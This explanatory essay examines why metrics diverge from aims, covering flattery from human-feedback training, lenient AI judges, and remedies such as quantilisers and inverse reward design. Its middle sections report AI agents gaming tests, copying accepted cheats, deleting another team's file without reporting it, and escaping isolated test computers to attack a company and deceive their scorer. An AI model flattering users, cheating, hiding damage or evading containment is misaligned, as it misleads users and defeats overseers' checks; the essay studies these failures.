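The live test could hardly have caught the problem because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked an answer when they read it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant and regret the advice a month later. A thumbs-up is a quick reaction, and OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

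OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders could not check how much each change contributed. But the company had little reason to exaggerate its own mistake, and the account fits what Sharma's team found in the raters' choices.

The AI Downside's *Why AI Agrees With You* (2026) calls flattery a structural result of training on human feedback. The OpenAI episode supports the weaker claim that human raters are tempted to reward flattery, but how much of it reaches users depends on what else the company rewards and tests for. OpenAI's previous version had also been trained on human feedback, and the company could return to it within days.

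### Automated judges

Human raters are slow, and they struggle to judge work that takes an AI agent hundreds of steps, such as rebooking a trip or repairing a program. Developers therefore often use another language model as the judge. They usually give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria to check, which brings back some of the problems of writing down a metric.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that see only a record of what an agent did. An agent might confirm a customer's identity, explain its plan and finish with a polite confirmation, even though the booking system had returned an error. A judge that is too impressed by the writing will pass the agent anyway. The researchers tested this on simulated customer service, where they could check the database to see whether the agent had done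 the job.

The researchers care most about the *false-pass rate*, the share of failed runs that a judge passes. This makes sense because wrongly failing a run means another attempt, whereas wrongly passing one can put a broken agent to work. The rate was 17.3% with a generic rubric. The researchers then had a program rewrite the rubric repeatedly, keeping versions that agreed better with the true outcomes of some example runs, and the rate fell to 11.5%.

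Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as many false passes, but the reduction is one third and rests on three runs. Overall, the two judges did not differ significantly in their agreement with the true outcomes. The same small model was also both agent and judge, and language models tend to favour their own writing. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can credit an agent for work it has not done, but weak evidence that this method of writing rubrics prevents it.

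A judge's mistakes matter more when its verdicts become a training objective. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer medical questions from rubric scores, while the researchers tracked its results on a harder, separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the separate score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the training score had reached 72%, but the separate score had slipped slightly to about 28%, so the 360 extra steps had brought no improvement on the separate questions. In a similar run on science questions, the separate score fell 22 points from its peak.

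### Code that passes its tests

Programmers seem to have an easier time evaluating a model, because they can run its code and see whether it works. A typical test feeds a program some inputs and checks the outputs, so the model's prose doesn't affect the result, but the test covers only the behaviour that someone thought to check.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared tests with human review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of it ready to use. Much of the code did its main job, but the agent had written too few tests, documented the work badly or ignored the project's conventions. METR estimated that fixing the code that passed would take a person a little under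 half an hour on average.

The earlier study covered only eighteen tasks, and METR's staff did the judging. In March 2026 METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark that uses tests to score AI agents' fixes for real software faults. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 fixes by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

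Maintainers were also inconsistent, approving only 68% of the human-written fixes METR showed them that their projects had already accepted. The estimate of one half already accounts for this. METR also notes that the agents got a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise after a reviewer's comments. So the study shows that the benchmark overstated how much finished work those agents produced, but it doesn't show that they were incapable of producing it.

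In both studies, the agents may have done their best at a task that the tests measured incompletely. An agent can also pass by cheating, such as by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Some may have taken that statement as permission. But agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

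### How often agents cheat

In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to manipulate a reward deliberately, because the models were not capable enough. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that were. Models have since become capable enough. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated computers and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

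The most recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The table gives results for nine of the models.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
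|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance.

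Other tests have found more cheating, particularly in cybersecurity, where a model has to find a hidden string of text and can often look up the answer instead. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 such tasks and checked every run. With ordinary instructions, all but one of the models cheated at least once, and 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the models were told to solve the tasks legitimately, given a list of forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure. However, four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions, and some cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test system.

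*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all the institute's tests of what models can do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found cheating by all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cybersecurity tests. Gray Swan's low figures for the same two companies came from different models and tasks, so they do not contradict these results. The results do mean that a model has no single cheating rate that an employer could rely on.

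### Whether cheating is inherent

Maier and colleagues think some misspecification is inevitable. They add that training would not produce a system that fully satisfied even a perfect objective, because the data are finite and the search for the best network always ends before finding it. Gray Swan's results are compatible with this, since even the best model cheated occasionally. But cheating rates vary almost eightyfold between models, so an imperfect objective need not lead to a high rate.

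CyberScoop reports that in the British tests, a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers attributed it to training methods. Gray Swan's figures for a single line of models suggest that developers can reduce the rate: Claude Opus went from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5. The table does not show what Anthropic changed, or whether the same change would work for other companies.

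An agent that cheats in only 0.8% of runs would still cheat 8,000 times in a million, and testers can count only the cheating they notice. Models might also behave better when they recognise a test. Now that the rates are public, developers have a reason to lower them. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but developers could write and train on similar ones, and a model that learned not to cheat in those scenarios might still cheat elsewhere.

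## Ways of narrowing the gap

A metric can diverge from an aim for several reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless against another. Keeping test questions secret, as Gray Swan does, would not help a subscriber whose music service counts the wrong thing.

### Instructions in the user's own words

On 13 October 2026 Meta announced that Facebook users could type in ordinary language what they want to see. They can also add or remove topics on the list of interests the software has inferred. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that the controls cover the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. Users who mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested" may also get a question about what they liked or disliked.

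Such controls help when a system misreads a user's behaviour. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing posts about the illness. The reader can now tell Facebook to stop showing them.

Suppose a user tells Facebook to show her less about an illness, and a week later she watches a video about it to the end. Facebook could treat her instruction as a command and ignore the video, or treat both as evidence of what she wants. According to Trattner, Meta says it combines instructions with its existing signals, which suggests it treats both as evidence. If an instruction took 5 points off a topic's score and each finished video added 1, five videos would cancel her instruction, though she never withdrew it.

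Weighing the two has some merit, because interests change and people forget to cancel old instructions. Trattner would let a mild request such as "show less" fade, but keep a pause or removal in force for its stated duration. Meta instead has requests on Threads last three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. The "Show more" button that Meta introduced on Facebook in 2022 raised a post's ranking score only temporarily, as Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed* explained.

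Instagram's system comes closest to what Trattner wants. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) say in *CLEAR*, Meta's own account of the system, that a user's additions and removals outrank anything the software infers later, until the user changes them. However, the extra weight a new interest gets in the ranking is meant to last only until the user's reactions provide enough evidence.

The team asked 393 users to check the interests the system had inferred, and the users rated about 88.5% of these interests accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without personal interest. In a randomised test, the full system raised by 33.5 percentage points the share of newly added interests that got a matching video the same day. Fetching extra videos on the topic contributed more than ranking them higher.

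Removing a topic is harder. In another randomised test, demoting similar videos reduced the share of removed topics that reappeared the same day by 11.8%, and by 24% after four weeks. Some removed topics still came back, even though the instruction remained on record.

People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched interests they had declared, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on each matching video and skipped slightly more of them. This comparison was not randomised, so the two sets of videos may have differed in other ways, such as length. Still, a platform that maximised viewing time might phase out the videos its users had asked for.

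### Getting people to use the controls

People don't benefit from controls they forget about. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave 15 people a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that let them write down what they wanted to see more of or avoid. Eight of them also got questions from the extension as they scrolled. For example, someone who had watched several gaming clips and then disliked one might get a suggestion to avoid video games.

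Over ten days, the people with prompts refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The other seven made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot that the extension existed. Videos that people had asked for made up 49% of the feeds with prompts and 20% of the feeds without prompts.

The prompts were only partly responsible for the result. For the group that received them, the extension also inserted matching videos and automatically simulated viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's recommender. The other group had to start the simulation by hand and seldom did. The study was also small, and it found no significant difference in how much unwanted content people saw. But prompts could still help when the reader watches a video on a topic she had removed, because the software could ask whether she has changed her mind.

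An ordinary recommender can also take written requests. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether items fitted a user's request, trained faster models to imitate those judgements, and added the faster models' predictions to the usual weighted signals. In a study of 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied, and engagement did not fall.

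Participants in *Bonsai* (2025), a study of feeds that people define in words, struggled to describe certain posts they disliked, and some would have preferred to give examples. This fits Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. *PILOT* (2025) studied feed controls on the social network Bluesky and found that people used quick reactions while browsing, and rules or written requests when they had something specific in mind. People also needed to see what the system had recorded before they could correct it.

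### More than one metric

A metric that determines people's rewards also has to stay accurate when they try to raise it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) considers a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic. Science, art and physical education count for nothing, so the school has a reason to cut them. Adding even a crude measure of time spent on art would reduce the pressure to drop art entirely.

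One objection to combining several metrics is that their weighted sum is itself a single metric. Suppose an inspector gives equal weight to reading, arithmetic and art, each scored out of 100. A school that scores 90, 90 and 0 averages 60, so the inspector ranks it above a school that scores 55 in all three, even though the first school has abandoned art.

Setting a minimum of 50 in each subject would rule out the first school. This works like guaranteeing the music subscriber two hours of songs that grow on her. But neither a minimum nor a sum protects a subject that nobody measures. Minimums and limits can also become targets. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's observation that after a regulation capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

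Another problem with the objection is that a sum can be a better single metric than the ones it combines. In the earlier example with normal errors, if each playlist had three ratings with independent and equally large errors, averaging them would raise the average true value of the highest-scoring of 1,000 playlists from 2.29 to 2.81. Averaging would not help if all three ratings had the same error. Similarly, Manheim points out that testing more subjects in schools does not help if pupils cheat on every test.

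Large platforms already combine metrics. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) says the company's feeds use many predictions, some based on behaviour and others on surveys. In currency trading, Saidd's reward with many components also beat a reward based on profit alone, though the evidence was weak.

### Keeping people guessing

Manheim also suggests keeping a metric secret, choosing part of it after the work is finished, or drawing it at random. Schools do something like this when they write a new exam each year. Secrecy tends not to last, because people see who gets rewarded and work out why. Choosing the metric afterwards can look unfair and can let managers favour their friends.

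Drawing a metric at random gives people who care only about their average payoff the same incentives as an equally weighted sum of the metrics. Suppose a company pays a £1,000 bonus for good performance on one of ten measures, drawn at random at the end of the year. An employee who fakes one measure has a one in ten chance of the bonus, which is worth £100 on average. If the company instead paid £100 for each measure, faking one would also be worth £100. The main advantage of the draw is that the company has to measure only one thing carefully, but employees may find the bonus arbitrary and stop trying to earn it.

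Manheim supports these strategies with examples rather than controlled trials. Hidden metrics are more clearly useful when training machines, because engineers can keep a measure out of the training and use it to decide when to stop.

### Stopping early

Early stopping requires two measures. Engineers train the system on a metric that is easy to compute and regularly check the results against a better one, such as careful human ratings. They stop training when the better measure stops rising, even if the first is still going up. This addresses failures in which a metric is a good guide at first but a poor one at extremes.

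In the experiment with medical rubrics, stopping when the separate score peaked would have avoided more than half of the training and a drop of about three percentage points. In the similar run on science questions, it would have prevented a much larger drop.

The better measure has to be trustworthy, and it usually costs more, which is why the engineers did not train on it. It also has to reveal harm early enough, which is impossible if the harm takes years to appear. If the system gets worse from the first step, as the legal model apparently did, the engineers need a different objective.

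### Choosing at random from the best

A *quantiliser* limits optimisation without needing a second measure. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the proposal, gives the example of a machine that has to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash.

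A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the plans that human traders use. It ranks them by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with more common plans more likely to be picked. If q is 1, it imitates the traders. As q approaches 0, it gets closer to always picking the highest-scoring plan the traders might use.

Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The actions it keeps have a total ordinary probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. All other actions get a probability of 0, except that one on the borderline may get something in between. For every action, therefore,

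Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the harm that the action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm and the sum on the right is the ordinary expected harm, so the first is at most 1/q times the second.

Suppose one ordinary trading plan in a thousand causes a crash, and a crash counts as 1 unit of harm. The expected harm of an ordinary plan is then 0.001. If q is 0.01, the quantiliser picks at random from the top-scoring 1% of ordinary plans, so its expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if all the plans that cause crashes are in that 1%. If they are no more common there than elsewhere, it stays at 0.001. A machine that always took the highest-scoring plan would cause a crash every time if that plan caused one.

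The bound holds even for harms that nobody has thought of, so the designers do not have to list them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that they can regard a class of actions as safe without trusting any individual action in it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related proof for a machine that sometimes observes a falsely high reward. If the machine picks at random among the situations with high observed rewards, it loses little on average as long as false readings are rare.

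But a one in ten chance of a crash is still dangerous. The bound also applies to each choice separately, so ten such choices could cause one crash on average, compared with 0.01 for ten ordinary plans. And it assumes that a plan does the same harm whether a quantiliser or a person uses it. If a hundred firms ran quantilisers that favoured the same few plans, a plan that was harmless when one trader used it might become harmful.

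Quantilisers also lose some performance. With normal errors, a service that picked at random from the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 playlists would get an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.29 for the top scorer. The top scorer was the best choice in that example, so picking at random would lower quality without any benefit.

The explainer *explained simply quantilizers* calls quantilisers theoretical, but best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, has a similar guarantee. The chance that a particular answer appears among the n is at most n times its chance of being produced in a single attempt, so expected harm is at most n times that of a single attempt. With n = 100, this is the same bound as for a quantiliser with q = 0.01. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless engineers add one.

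### Treating the objective as a clue

Under all the remedies so far, the machine still takes its objective literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the machine should treat the objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. An employee does this when he is told to cut costs and assumes this doesn't include cancelling the fire insurance.

In one example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass where possible. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths, so her objective does not mention lava. If the robot encounters lava, it may drive straight into it.

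The proposed method asks which true objectives would have led Alice to write what she wrote. It assumes that she picked an objective that worked well in the places she had in mind:

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in those places),

where β measures how good she is at choosing objectives. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true objective.

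Suppose a short route to the target takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a long route takes 9 steps and avoids it. Each step scores −1. For simplicity, suppose Alice might value a square of lava at −100, 0 or +100, and the robot initially assigns these values equal probability. The places she had in mind contained no lava, so her stated objective would have worked equally well in all three cases. The robot therefore still assigns them equal probability.

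On average, lava is worth 0, so a robot that maximised expected value would take the short route, worth −5, instead of the long one, worth −9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare worst cases. The short route is worth −105 at worst, and the long route is worth −9 whatever Alice thinks of lava, so the robot takes the long route.

The same caution can prevent some reward hacking. In another test, two sensors always agreed during training, but later some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The objective relied on only one sensor. A robot that followed it literally could go to the misleading squares, while the cautious robot went to a target that registered on both sensors.

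In simulations, robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the objective literally. Avoiding lava was harder when software had already classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because the software could label lava as the target. The designers were also simulated. The method works only if the candidate objectives include one close to the true objective, a condition that Armstrong also expected to be hard to meet.

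The robot's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the next step is for the robot to ask the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes another method, in which designers write a separate objective for each of several environments and the objectives are combined as clues to a single aim. This made the designers' work easier and improved the results.

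A music service could apply the idea to the phone playing in an empty kitchen. If someone was in the room during every test, recorded minutes and heard minutes were the same, so the tests cannot show which one the designers wanted to maximise. If nobody has touched the phone for three hours, the software should be unsure whether playing more music is good, and could ask whether anyone is listening.

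### Leaving the choice to a person

A service can also offer a few options and let the person choose. This suits the woman who thinks neither *Tokyo Story* nor *Some Like It Hot* is the better film, since the software doesn't have to rank one above the other. People can also use facts that the score leaves out, such as who is coming to dinner.

The benefit depends on how the person chooses. Suppose the service shows its ten highest-scoring playlists out of 1,000, again with normal errors.

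| How she chooses from the ten | Average true value |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.9 |
| Takes the top scorer | 2.3 |
| Judges each one perfectly | 3.0 |

A perfect metric would have led to a playlist worth 3.2, so a person with good judgement recovers most of the value lost by relying on the score alone. A person who just follows the score adds nothing, and one who ignores it without knowing better does worse than the software, as most of the bail judges did.

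People are more likely to improve on a score when they have time to look closely and know what it misses. The maintainers in METR's study found faults that the tests had missed, whereas the hurried raters in Wen's experiment approved many wrong answers. Manheim adds that workers can exploit human judgement too, for instance by currying favour with their raters, much as chatbots learned to flatter.

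A shortlist can also limit the choice too much. If all ten videos on it tempt people to keep watching, choosing between them will not help someone who wanted to go to bed. A recommender's user already makes the final click, but she may do so on impulse. She might choose better if she set a limit or picked the evening's videos beforehand.

To find out whether reviewers are just following the score, a company could ask them to record their own verdicts before they see it. It could also slip in some high-scoring options with known faults and count how many the reviewers reject. If the reviewers approve nearly all of these faulty options, they are adding little judgement of their own.

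### Matching remedies to causes

A Bayesian correction deals with lucky errors in the scores. Other causes need other remedies.

| Why the metric and the aim diverge | Remedy to try | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The system misreads behaviour as preference | Ask people, and keep their instructions in force | They forget the controls or cannot describe what they want |
| The metric omits something known to matter | Add a metric for it, with a minimum level | Something else that matters goes unmeasured |
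| People learn to game the metric | Hide it or vary it | The secret leaks, or people find the rewards arbitrary |
| The metric misleads at extreme scores | Stop early, or use a quantiliser | The harm appears late, or ordinary actions are already too risky |
| The system meets a situation nobody considered | Treat the objective as evidence, and ask when unsure | The true aim is not among the candidates |
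| The score lacks facts about the case, or the options have no common scale | Let a person choose | The person merely follows the score |
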